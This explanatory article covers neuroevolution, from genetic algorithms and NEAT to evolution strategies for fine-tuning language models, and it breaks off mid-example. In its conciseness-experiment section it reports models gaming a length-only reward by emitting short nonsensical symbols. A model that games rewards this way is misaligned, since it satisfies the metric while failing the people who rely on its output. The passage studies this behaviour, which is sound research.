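# Neuroevolution for global problems and its limits in safety-critical use

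## What is neuroevolution, and why is it proposed for global problems?

Neuroevolution finds artificial neural networks by variation and selection. A program generates many candidate networks, scores each one on a task, discards the poor ones, makes altered copies of the good ones, and repeats. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s, often with simulated robots and games. More recently, some have proposed it for much larger problems, such as containing a pandemic or deciding how a country should use its land, where no one knows the right decisions in advance. Mistakes in these areas can do great harm, as can mistakes by an evolved network that steers a vehicle. How well anyone can check such a network before it is used depends partly on how the search produced it.

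### Networks and the evolutionary cycle

A neural network is a mathematical function computed by many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed curve to the sum. For example, with inputs of 0.5 and 2, weights of 1 and −0.3, and a bias of 0.2, the sum is 0.1. The hyperbolic tangent, a common S-shaped curve, turns that into slightly less than 0.1. The result then becomes an input to other neurons. A network's structure, or topology, consists of its neurons and the connections between them.

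Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen write out a small example in a chapter of their textbook on the field, *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*. An input x passes through two intermediate ("hidden") layers to an output y:

h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂)

y = g(W₃h₂ + b₃)

The W's hold the weights, the b's hold the biases, and f and g are the curves. If we put all the weights and biases into one list W, the whole network is y = F(x, W). One of the tasks in the chapter is a simulated two-legged walker, where x is 24 sensor readings and y is the torque on four motors. With 40 neurons in each hidden layer, W would hold 2,804 numbers. Nobody can work out by hand which values would make the machine walk, so a program has to search for them.

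The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes the evolutionary version of that search with 100 random sets of weights. Each set is a genome, the code from which the program builds a network, and all 100 form the population. Each network attempts the task and receives a score, called its fitness, that determines whether it survives. The program keeps the best 20 and replaces the other 80 with their offspring. Crossover makes a new genome by choosing at random between the weights of two or more parents, in the hope of combining their strengths. Mutation picks a weight and changes it at random, which brings in values that no parent had. The program repeats this cycle, called a generation, until some network does well enough. Three hundred generations can mean 30,000 attempts at the task, which is one reason nearly all of this work is done in simulation.

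This is a genetic algorithm that keeps the network's structure fixed. Other methods also mutate the structure by adding neurons and connections. The best known is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). Evolution strategies, which are closely related, make many perturbed copies of a single set of weights, then move the weights toward the copies that scored well.

### How it differs from gradient descent and reinforcement learning

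Most neural networks in use today are trained by gradient descent. In its standard form, the program has examples with known answers and an error function that measures how far the network's outputs are from them. Backpropagation computes how the error would change if each weight grew slightly, and the program then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. For the walker-sized network above, one pass gives 2,804 numbers, one for each weight, while a fitness score gives only one number for the whole network.

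Gradient-based training needs a differentiable error, meaning that a small change in a weight must produce a smooth change in the error that the program can calculate. Outcomes such as whether a robot arm picked up an object or which player won a game don't meet this requirement. Evolution can still use them because it only has to rank the candidates.

When a usable gradient exists, methods that ignore it tend to perform worse. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* compares backpropagation with two evolutionary methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a small network, a population of 101 and 300 rounds of training. Backpropagation got 98.9% of the test digits right, CMA-ES, an elaborate evolutionary method, got 98.1%, and a simple genetic algorithm got 82.4%. The comparison rests on a single run, so the gap of under one point between backpropagation and CMA-ES means little,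 though the sixteen-point gap between backpropagation and the genetic algorithm is harder to attribute to chance.

Reinforcement learning is the more similar alternative, since it also doesn't need correct answers. The network acts and receives rewards, and the algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, distinguishes the two methods by where they introduce randomness. Reinforcement learning often varies the actions, so the same walker tries a slightly different torque at one step and the algorithm works out whether that helped. In neuroevolution, the network itself varies. Each walker covers the whole course, behaving consistently throughout, and the program compares total scores at the end. The evolved network therefore changes only between attempts, as *Playing Atari with few neurons* points out.

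Neuroevolution helps when the only feedback comes at the end of a trial. It is wasteful when useful rewards arrive at every step, and the textbook acknowledges that reinforcement learning then often needs fewer trials. It also acknowledges that evolution is poorly suited to tasks where the network must adapt in real time. The usual criticism of reinforcement learning is that it improves one solution gradually and can get stuck at a local optimum, while an evolving population explores several solutions at once.

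### From the first experiments to the textbook

Early experiments disagreed about whether genetic algorithms trained neural networks better than backpropagation. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms* (Montana and Davis, 1989) reported better results from a genetic algorithm in classifying sonar images. A year later, *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training* (Kitano, 1990) compared the two methods more systematically and found that genetic search at best matched the faster versions of backpropagation on very small networks and was far less efficient on larger ones. Harp, Samad and Guha evolved the network's structure, at a time when most others evolved only the weights of an already designed network. During the 1990s the work spread to control and artificial life, and in 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose bodies and controllers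 developed together. NEAT followed from the University of Texas at Austin, where Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Neural Network Topologies*, described neuroevolution as the strongest method on pole balancing, a standard control test at the time. According to the textbook, more than two hundred later methods build on NEAT.

Interest in evolution as a training method shrank considerably after fast graphics processors sped up gradient descent, as *A Study of Hybrid and Evolutionary Metaheuristics* (2025) recounts. Two papers in 2017 revived some of that interest. Tim Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies could match reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. Such, Stanley, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a plain genetic algorithm to evolve networks with over four million weights, with good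 results on Atari games and simulated humanoid walking. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, have since applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights. The textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen appeared free online in 2025, and Cognizant's *Introducing Neuroevolution* (2025) announced it that November. The bookseller Schweitzer Online's listing, *Neuroevolution* (2026), gave a publication date of about 6 October 2026 for the MIT Press print edition.

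### The case for using it on policy problems

To motivate applied work on neuroevolution, Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues argue in *Neuroevolution*, a set of slides for a talk, that organisations have plenty of data and can build predictive models, but the optimal decisions are unknown, so there are no examples of them to imitate. For example, a health service with good records can forecast how many patients will arrive next month and still not know how best to respond.

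*Neuroevolution of Behavior*, the textbook chapter on decision making, adds several features of policy problems that seem to suit evolution. Many variables interact, so their effects cannot just be added together, and the observations are noisy and incomplete. There are also very many options. A government that can set ten measures at four levels each has just over a million combinations for a single week, and a policy has to map every situation to one of them. The goals also conflict, most obviously when one of them is cost.

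Evolving a population of policies is useful when goals conflict. Suppose one policy saves more lives and another costs less. To search for a single best policy, someone must first decide how many pounds a life is worth. An evolutionary search can keep both policies, along with many in between, and return a Pareto front, which is the set of solutions in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. The decision maker can then see the trade-offs before choosing. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon et al., 2020) also argues that a population copes better with deceptive problems, in which steps that look like improvements lead away from the best solution.

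Nobody may try out 30,000 pandemic policies on a real population, so the proposed answer is a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and stands in for the real world. The surrogate learns from historical records which outcomes followed which actions, and the program scores each candidate network on the outcomes the surrogate predicts. Researchers have built policies for COVID-19 restrictions in this way. *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides by Miikkulainen (2026), lists "solving global challenges like climate change and healthcare" among the method's uses.

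This favours evolution in particular less than the textbook's opening chapter suggests. *Introduction* states that gradient descent cannot be used for such decisions because the right answers are not known, but many reinforcement learning methods use gradients without needing right answers. If the surrogate is a neural network, a program can often compute gradients through it as well. Evolution still has substantial advantages. It can handle surrogates and constraints that have no gradient, and it produces a whole set of trade-offs in one run, where a gradient method would typically need a separate run for each or some additional technique.

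The chapter also presents neuroevolution as suited to "ill-defined" goals. That may be true in principle, but *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) observes that much of the literature evaluates its networks against fairly explicit objectives, such as fixed benchmarks and contests with clear winners. Public policy has few objectives this explicit.

Relying on the surrogate is the boldest step in the argument. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* states that these models capture statistical correlations, not the underlying processes, and holds that correlations are enough for evaluating strategies. That is sometimes true, but if a government closes schools whenever hospitals fill up, closed schools and full hospitals will appear together in the data, and a model trained on that data could wrongly predict that closing schools fills hospitals. Because the search uses the surrogate's scores to select strategies,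 such an error could lead it to favor poor ones.

Much of the applied work on policy comes from one group, at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Miikkulainen is vice president of AI research at the lab and a professor of computer science at the university. Cognizant is an information-technology company that sells AI services to other businesses. A success that only this group has reported therefore deserves less weight than one that outsiders have reproduced, although these ties don't make the results wrong and the group publishes its methods in detail.

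### Checking a network, and letting it act

A system is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. A passenger lift is an everyday example. The specification of its controller states what the controller must and must not do. For example, it might require that the car never move while a door is open.

Testing means running the controller on chosen cases and observing what it does. An engineer might send the lift on a thousand journeys, some of them with a bag jammed in the door. A single failure proves that there is a fault, but if every journey succeeds, the engineer still doesn't know how the controller would respond to a combination of buttons and sensor readings that wasn't tested.

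Verification is the general term for checking a system against its specification, and testing is one way of doing it. Formal verification is much stricter because it requires a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. For the lift, it could show that no sequence of button presses makes the controller power the motor while the door sensor reads "open". The proof covers only what it states, so it remains valid even if the sensor sticks at "closed" and the car can move with its door open.

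Validation means checking that the system, built as specified, is the one people need. Suppose a lift's specification lets the doors close after one second, and they always do. The lift passes verification because it meets the specification, but it fails validation because a man with a walking frame cannot get in before the doors close.

A fitness score is a test result. A network that survives three hundred generations has scored well on the cases the program tried, but the evolutionary cycle alone does not prove that it will perform well on any others.

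The further evidence a network needs depends on whether it advises a person or acts directly. The textbook proposes neuroevolution for both advisory uses, such as medical treatment plans and pandemic measures, and direct control of cars, planes and robots. When a network recommends closing restaurants for two weeks, an official can read the recommendation, compare it with other advice, and refuse. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* relies on this kind of human review. It holds that because people remain responsible for deploying the strategies, the strategies must come with explanations and a measure of confidence, and decision makers must be able to try out alternatives. Nobody can review each command from a network that sets a drone's motors many times a second, so most of the evidence that it is safe has to exist before take-off.

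Advice can also be safety-critical, because a bad pandemic plan may kill far more people than a drone crash. Human review protects people only if the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to reject a recommendation. If an official approves every recommendation without reading it, the network is effectively in control.

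## How does evolution set a network's weights, and does it scale?

Once a network's structure is fixed, evolving it means searching for one list of numbers. Researchers usually write this list as θ (theta) and the resulting network's fitness as F(θ). For the two-legged walker described earlier, θ has 2,804 entries and F(θ) is the total score for one attempt at the course. Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies search for θ in different ways, and the difference matters more as θ grows to millions or billions of entries.

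### Genetic algorithms on a list of weights

Many recent comparisons use a simpler genetic algorithm, without crossover. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. The program keeps an archive of N networks. In each generation, it picks parents from the archive at random, makes offspring by adding Gaussian noise to the parents' weights, and keeps the fittest N networks from the archive and the offspring combined. With Gaussian noise, small changes are common and large ones are rare, and a setting called σ (sigma) controls the typical size of a change.

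Suppose a network has a single weight w and its score is F(w) = −(w − 3)², which reaches its maximum of zero at w = 3. The archive holds one network, at w = 0, with a score of −9. Random mutation produces two offspring, at w = 0.8 and w = −0.5, which score −4.84 and −12.25. The program keeps the network at 0.8, discards the other two, and mutates again from there. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the archive would be the same if the offspring at −0.5 had scored −1,000.

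A mutation of the walker changes all 2,804 weights at once, and the single score can't show which changes helped. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, say that on hard control problems this weak feedback makes searches unstable and causes them to settle too early.

### Evolution strategies, one step at a time

Evolution strategies (ES) use the bad scores too. The program keeps one list of weights, tries many random changes to it, and moves the list in a direction that depends on how every one of them scored. Strictly speaking, it improves a smoothed version of the fitness:

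F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here ε (epsilon) is a list of random numbers as long as θ, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and E stands for the average over all such draws. F_σ(θ) is therefore the score the network would get on average if someone jiggled all its weights by about σ. To raise it, the program draws N perturbations ε₁ to ε_N, scores each perturbed network, and applies this update:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

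The sum multiplies each perturbation by its score, so θ moves more towards the perturbations that scored well. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far θ moves.

Take the one-weight network again, with w = 0, σ = 1 and α = 0.1. Suppose the two perturbations are +1 and −1:

F(0 + 1) = −(1 − 3)² = −4

F(0 − 1) = −(−1 − 3)² = −16

estimated gradient = ½ · [(−4)(+1) + (−16)(−1)] = ½ · 12 = 6

new w = 0 + 0.1 · 6 = 0.6

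The true gradient of F at w = 0 is −2(0 − 3), or 6, the same as the estimate. The step raises the score from −9 to −5.76. The program uses both perturbed networks to compute the step, then discards them.

The estimate is exact here because the two perturbations mirror each other and F is a parabola. With only the first perturbation, the estimate would have been −4 and w would have moved away from 3. Random draws often produce such errors, and averaging over a larger N reduces them. Programs also usually standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. This turns −4 and −16 into +1 and −1, so θ moves away from perturbations that score below average. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that standardising was important for language models, but that mirrored pairs gave no advantage.

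Multiplying noise by scores yields a gradient because F_σ(θ) is an average of F over the points x around θ, weighted by a bell curve centred on θ. If θ shifts a little, F at each point x stays the same and only the bell curve moves, so F doesn't have to be differentiated. The bell curve's derivative with respect to θ is the curve itself times (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ for x = θ + σε. The gradient of F_σ is therefore the average of F(θ + σε) · ε/σ, which the sum in the update estimates from N samples.

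This is why evolution strategies can use a score with no usable gradient. Suppose a robot succeeds, scoring 1, whenever w is above 3, and otherwise scores 0. At w = 2 the score is flat, so gradient descent can't improve w. With σ = 1, though, about 16% of perturbed networks succeed from w = 2 and about 18% from w = 2.1, so the smoothed score rises as w moves toward 3. The drawback of smoothing is that the search tends to miss networks that work well only with very exact weights, because most of their perturbed copies fail.

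An evolution strategy also takes less memory than backpropagation because it only runs networks forwards. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers, so the computer has to store intermediate results from the forward run, and the usual optimisers store further numbers for every weight. The work of an evolution strategy divides easily between machines. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a short number called a seed, so machines that share their seeds can each rebuild all the perturbations and need to exchange only seeds and scores, even when the network is very large.

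### From thousands of weights to billions

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes, using 1,440 processor cores on 80 machines. With 720 cores, they trained networks to play Atari games in an hour. The robot controllers were small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much play to match a standard reinforcement learning method on most of the games, although each frame took less computation.

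Such and colleagues used the seed trick in a genetic algorithm to evolve networks with over four million weights. They stored each network as the seed of its first ancestor plus one seed for every mutation since, so a network a hundred generations old needed only about a hundred numbers. Training on an Atari game took roughly four hours on one desktop computer or one hour on 720 cores.

Earlier studies of evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks of a few million weights at most. Language models have a thousand times as many weights, and most researchers assumed that evolution strategies wouldn't scale to them. If the population had to grow in proportion, a model with billions of weights would need millions of perturbed copies at every step.

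Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30. They fine-tuned existing language models from the Qwen and Llama families, training them further on a particular task by applying the update to every weight. For their mathematics experiments, they set σ to 0.001 and α to 0.0005. They call the small population counterintuitive and suggest that it may be enough because fine-tuning a language model depends on far fewer directions than the model has weights. Ba and colleagues later found that larger models needed smaller populations, which fits that suggestion.

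Qiu's group compared ES with two reinforcement learning methods, mainly on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 5 + 7. The reward comes only at the end. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keeps each change to the model small and uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network, samples several answers to the same question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely.

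In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, ES scored highest on every model. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 60.5% of the puzzles when trained with ES, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run and 20.1% for PPO. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, solved 14.4% with ES and less than 1% with GRPO or PPO.

The revised version of February 2026 adds more reinforcement learning baselines, and one of them greatly changes that last result. GRPO now reaches 13.0% on the smallest model, so the apparent limit of reinforcement learning came mostly from one implementation. The abstract is also more careful. It no longer lists sample efficiency among the advantages of ES, and it now claims that ES outperforms "established RL implementations" rather than existing methods in general. It still claims better tolerance of delayed rewards, less reward hacking and more stable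 training.

The revision also adds tests on school and competition mathematics, where ES does about as well as strong reinforcement learning models from other groups. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the base model scored 53.0%, three ES models scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, and three reinforcement learning models scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. Results vary much more on AIME 2024, a competition set of only 30 problems, where the ES models solved between six and ten. ES also raised a 3-billion-weight model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5% and a 14-billion-weight model's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5%. However, the main results for these two tasks compare ES only with the untrained model.

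Running the population is still slow because each of the 30 candidates is a different copy of the whole model, and graphics processors are fastest when many inputs pass through the same weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) speeds this up with low-rank perturbations. Instead of adding an independent random number to each entry of a weight matrix, as ordinary ES does, the method adds the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The processor can do the large multiplication once with the shared weights, then add a correction for each candidate that takes little compute. The update sums many different perturbations, so it isn't restricted in the way each one is. The paper reports training about a hundred times faster with large populations, and results competitive with GRPO on reasoning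 tasks.

### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues also tested what a model does when the reward leaves out something important. They rewarded a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for short answers, but not for correct ones. A model can earn this reward with a brief, sensible reply or with a short, worthless one. They measured how far each model drifted from the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more.

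GRPO often includes a penalty on this divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. With no penalty, or a very weak one (a coefficient of 0.01), GRPO sometimes produced strings of nonsensical symbols, which scored well because they were short. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES had no penalty and produced no such answers. Its two best settings earned average rewards of 0.889 and 0.919, with divergences of 0.27 and 0.81. The two GRPO settings that never produced nonsensical answers earned 0.881 and 0.911, with divergences of 1.38 and 1.59.

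Across the four runs of each setting, rewards varied far less with ES than with GRPO. The paper reports that the spread of GRPO's rewards was 15.5 times that of ES, but this ratio compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. Averaging over the settings still gives a ratio of about nine.

Two differences between the methods might explain the result. GRPO introduces randomness at every word, so over a long answer it has many chances to produce a symbol that happens to earn a high reward, and it then reinforces that symbol. ES perturbs the weights once for a whole answer. It also rewards a list of weights only if nearby lists score well, and Qiu's group argue that this is seldom the case when a list scores well through a trick.

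That second argument applies only to fragile tricks, because smoothing does not remove a worthless behaviour that still scores well when the weights change slightly. The experiment covers one reward and one family of models, so it supports a claim about this kind of gaming more than a claim of general immunity. The paper also suggests that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. This is an inference from the reward-hacking results, and later work on how ES affects a model's other abilities makes it look doubtful.

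### Does it really beat reinforcement learning?

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reran the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained two small models on 200 examples from each of four tasks, using the ES code from Qiu's group and a GRPO implementation from VERL, a widely used training library. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi's group describe ES as within three or four percentage points of GRPO. That is accurate for most of the comparisons, but GRPO led by more than 22 points when the 1-billion-weight Llama model was trained on Countdown.

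Three months later, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tested a newer 4-billion-weight Qwen model in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, again with 200 training examples per task and a population of 30. After 100 steps, ES was more accurate on three of their four tasks but less accurate on chemistry questions, at 68.1% against 74.9%. After 300 steps, it was more accurate on all four.

All three groups trained models on Countdown:

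| Study | Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, first version | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues, first version | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues, 100 steps | Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.1% | 74.5% |

On the Llama model, the two groups got nearly the same result from ES but very different results from GRPO. On the smaller Qwen model, their GRPO results differed by over 40 points and their ES results by 16. Most of the disagreement about which method performs better therefore seems to come from how well each group got GRPO to work. Abdi and colleagues mention GRPO implementations, settings and evaluation methods as possible causes. The revised figure for the smallest Qwen model also supports this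 explanation.

ES roughly matches the accuracy of well-tuned reinforcement learning on these tasks, and sometimes exceeds it. That is still surprising for a method that does not use gradients, given how badly a simple genetic algorithm did against backpropagation on handwritten digits.

Accuracy on a single attempt may also miss whether a model can solve a problem in several attempts. Ba and colleagues measured this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16. They gave GRPO and ES the same amount of computation and trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a fourth on harder ones. GRPO improved more on single answers, but ES had the higher average at 16 and 32 answers. After the GSM8K training, GRPO scored below the untrained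 model at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO makes answers that already work more likely, which can reduce the chance of rarer answers that would have solved other problems.

Ba's group prove that sampling from a varied population finds a correct answer at least as often as sampling from one model with the same average success rate. In an extreme case, where one model always solves a problem and another never does, taking one answer from each always yields a correct one. Two answers from a single model that succeeds half the time include a correct one only 75% of the time. But the final ES model is a single model, and their proof that it keeps the population's advantage requires extra conditions.

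### What the model forgets

Abdi and colleagues mainly studied whether training on a new task damages old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. While the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model learned Countdown, they repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% from its best value with ES but stayed level with GRPO. The ES model had learned nearly all it would learn about Countdown by step 200, but its HellaSwag score kept falling after that.

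They also compared the weights before and after training. GRPO left about 95% of them practically unchanged, whereas ES changed nearly all. After 500 steps, the total change under ES was about a thousand times larger.

Hoy and colleagues worked out why the change is so large. Most directions in which θ can move have almost no effect on the score for the task at hand. Along these directions, the scores barely depend on the perturbations, so each update is mostly noise and θ wanders at random. The squared length of the total change grows with both the number of weights, d, and the number of steps, T, and comes to α²dT/N.

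With the experiment's settings of α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives a length of about 87 after the first task's 100 steps, and the measured length was 87.28. After four tasks, or 400 steps, the formula gives 173, and the measured length was 173.00. Almost all of the movement is therefore aimless. Each weight moves by only about 0.001 during the first task, but the total is large because there are 4 billion weights. GRPO's changes in the same experiment had lengths between 1.00 and 1.84, so ES moved the weights roughly 90 to 110 times as far.

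Running only 30 perturbed copies takes little compute but leaves a lot of noise in each update, because the noise falls as the population size N grows. A population four times as large would halve the random drift in θ but take four times the compute per step. Stopping early also limits the drift, which continues after the model has stopped improving on the task. When Hoy's group trained their model on the four tasks in sequence, 300 steps per task clearly reduced performance on the earlier tasks, while with 100 steps it stayed about as stable as with GRPO.

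Even at 100 steps, ES lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3, so ES doesn't make a model worse at everything else.

Hoy's group can also explain the low divergence that Qiu and colleagues reported in the conciseness experiment. After training on Countdown alone, ES had shifted the model's answers on that task less than GRPO had. But training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and by 0.01 under GRPO, which a test confined to the trained task would miss. The size of the effect varied a lot across random seeds, and there were only three seeds.

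It is less clear whether the wandering causes the forgetting. Hoy and colleagues found that pushing the weights along the ES direction harmed other abilities in much the same way as pushing them in a random direction, which suggests that distance alone does some damage. Ba and colleagues disagree. They found that a small share of the changes, the largest ones, produced the gains on the task, and that under suitable settings the weights could move far while the model kept most of its other abilities. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small training set, in this case 200 examples. Both explanations could hold, and varying the number of examples while keeping the distance constant would help to separate them.

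Model size might also affect forgetting. Abdi's group saw forgetting in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but tested only one old ability in one model. Hoy's group saw milder forgetting in a model nearly three times as large. The two studies also differ in the number of steps, the model generation and the tests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Qiu's group revised their paper in early February 2026, days after Abdi's appeared, but the revision doesn't cite it. Later that month, Cognizant's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) announced four follow-up research directions and again presented ES as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning. Qiu's and Abdi's papers have since appeared at major machine learning and language-processing conferences, respectively, so peer review hasn't settled the matter either. In October 2026, Nisioti and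 colleagues still described the evidence on forgetting in language models as inconclusive.

### Learning one task after another

Outside language models, networks trained with evolution strategies can forget less than those trained with reinforcement learning. Nisioti and colleagues, including Sebastian Risi, who co-wrote the neuroevolution textbook, trained networks from scratch on sequences of 20 tasks, without signalling when the task changed. The networks had between 371 and 1.1 million weights. The problems were balancing poles, driving a car up a hill, navigating rooms, controlling a running robot and solving physics puzzles from images. Between tasks, the researchers changed the sensor readings, the physics or the effect of each action, or loaded a new level. Some sequences alternated between two tasks, which makes it possible for one network to handle both.

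Each method's score was what it learned minus what it forgot. By this measure, ES significantly beat every form of reinforcement learning in eight of 18 settings, and no reinforcement learning method significantly beat every evolutionary method. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten of the settings, but it forgot more than ES in all of them.

They explain both results in terms of the region of weights around a solution in which the network still works. ES scores a network by how well its perturbed neighbours perform, so it tends to end up in the middle of a wide region. Wide regions for two successive tasks are more likely to overlap, and in the overlap a network can learn the new task without losing the old one. They tested this by perturbing trained networks. ES had the widest regions of all the methods, and methods whose regions overlapped more also did better on the combined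 measure. A genetic algorithm keeps a more scattered population. When a new task arrives, some member may already suit it, and selection then lets that member's descendants take over, which reduces performance on the old task.

ES still failed in some settings. When the researchers reversed the actions in two of the control tasks, nearly every perturbed copy of the ES network scored equally badly, so there were no useful differences in score to guide the update. ES learned only one of the two versions, while the genetic algorithm learned both. On the running robot, reinforcement learning scored higher than either evolutionary method even when the task never changed. Good gaits seem to need finely tuned weights, which gradient steps can find but smoothing obscures.

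These results conflict with the forgetting in language models less than they may seem to. Nisioti's networks started with no skills and could lose only those that earlier fitness scores had selected for. A language model starts with many abilities from its original training, few of which affect its Countdown score. Selection on that score doesn't preserve the rest as the weights change, so anyone who needs those abilities afterwards has to test for them separately.

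## How does evolution build a network's structure?

In the searches described so far, a person chose the network's structure. For example, the two-legged walker's network was given 40 neurons in each hidden layer, and a different arrangement might have learned to walk sooner. Evolution can search for the structure too, with mutations that add neurons and connections. This makes crossover much harder, because the program has to combine two networks that may not have the same parts.

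### Why crossover breaks networks

Suppose a network that balances two poles on a cart has three hidden neurons. A responds to the cart's position, B to the long pole and C to the short pole. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output as long as each keeps its own connections, so a network that lists them as A, B, C computes the same function as one that lists them as C, B, A. But if crossover takes the first two neurons from one of these networks and the third from the other, the child is either A, B, A, which has no neuron for the short pole, or C, B, C, which has none for the cart. Probably neither child can balance the poles, even though both parents can.

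Researchers call this the competing conventions problem. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways, ten in more than 3.6 million, and the 40 in one of the walker's layers in about 8 × 10⁴⁷. Closely related networks usually share an order, so crossover does the most damage when it combines networks whose ancestors separated long ago.

Crossover becomes harder when the structure can change, because genomes then differ in length and the fifth gene in one may describe a different connection from the fifth gene in another. Some researchers in the 1990s gave up crossover and relied on mutation. Others exchanged whole pieces of network, hoping that each piece did a self-contained job.

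### How NEAT matches genes

NEAT solves the matching problem by recording when each gene first appeared, as Stanley and Miikkulainen explain in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002). The genome is a list of connections. Their example has three inputs, one output (neuron 4) and one hidden neuron (neuron 5):

| Innovation number | From | To | Weight | Enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
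| 1 | input 1 | output 4 | 0.7 | yes |
| 2 | input 2 | output 4 | −0.5 | no |
| 3 | input 3 | output 4 | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | input 2 | hidden 5 | 0.2 | yes |
| 5 | hidden 5 | output 4 | 0.4 | yes |
| 6 | input 1 | hidden 5 | 0.6 | yes |
| 11 | output 4 | hidden 5 | 0.6 | yes |

Besides changing weights, NEAT has two kinds of mutation. One adds a connection with a random weight between two neurons that had none. Gene 11 is an example, and it creates a loop because it runs backwards from the output. The other adds a neuron by splitting an existing connection. To insert neuron 5 into the connection from input 2 to the output, NEAT disabled gene 2 and added genes 4 and 5.

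When NEAT splits a connection to add a neuron, it gives the incoming connection a weight of 1 and the outgoing one the old weight. This keeps the disturbance small, but the new neuron also applies its activation function to the signal. With NEAT's function, 1/(1 + e^(−4.9x)), splitting a connection of weight −0.5 changes its contribution from 0 to −0.25 when the input is 0, and from −0.25 to about −0.46 when the input is 0.5. A network therefore often scores worse after gaining a neuron, until later mutations adjust the surrounding weights.

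The innovation numbers come from a single count kept throughout the search. Each new connection gene gets the next number, and its descendants keep it. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. The program can then use the numbers to line up two genomes of different lengths without analysing what either network does. Genes with a shared origin may no longer do the same job, since their weights may have changed a great deal, but origin is a much better guide to what a gene does than its position in the genome.

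When NEAT crosses two parents with the innovation numbers {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10}, genes 1 to 5 match, and the child inherits each of them from either parent at random. It inherits unmatched genes only from the fitter parent. If the second parent is fitter, the child has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10, but not 8. Unless the parents are equally fit, the child has the same list of connections as the fitter parent. NEAT's crossover therefore mostly mixes weights and seldom combines new structures from both parents.

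### Species and the distance between networks

A network that has just gained a neuron would usually lose to simpler networks with well-tuned weights, even if the neuron would have been useful later. NEAT protects it by dividing the population into species and making networks compete mainly within their own. To decide which networks belong together, it calculates a distance:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

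E is the number of excess genes, whose innovation numbers are higher than any in the other genome. D is the number of disjoint genes, which have no match but fall within the other genome's range. W is the average difference between the weights of matching genes, N is the number of genes in the larger genome, and the c's set how much each term counts.

For the two parents above, genes 9 and 10 are excess and genes 6, 7 and 8 are disjoint, so E = 2 and D = 3. Suppose W is 0.5. Most of the 2002 experiments used c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4, which gives

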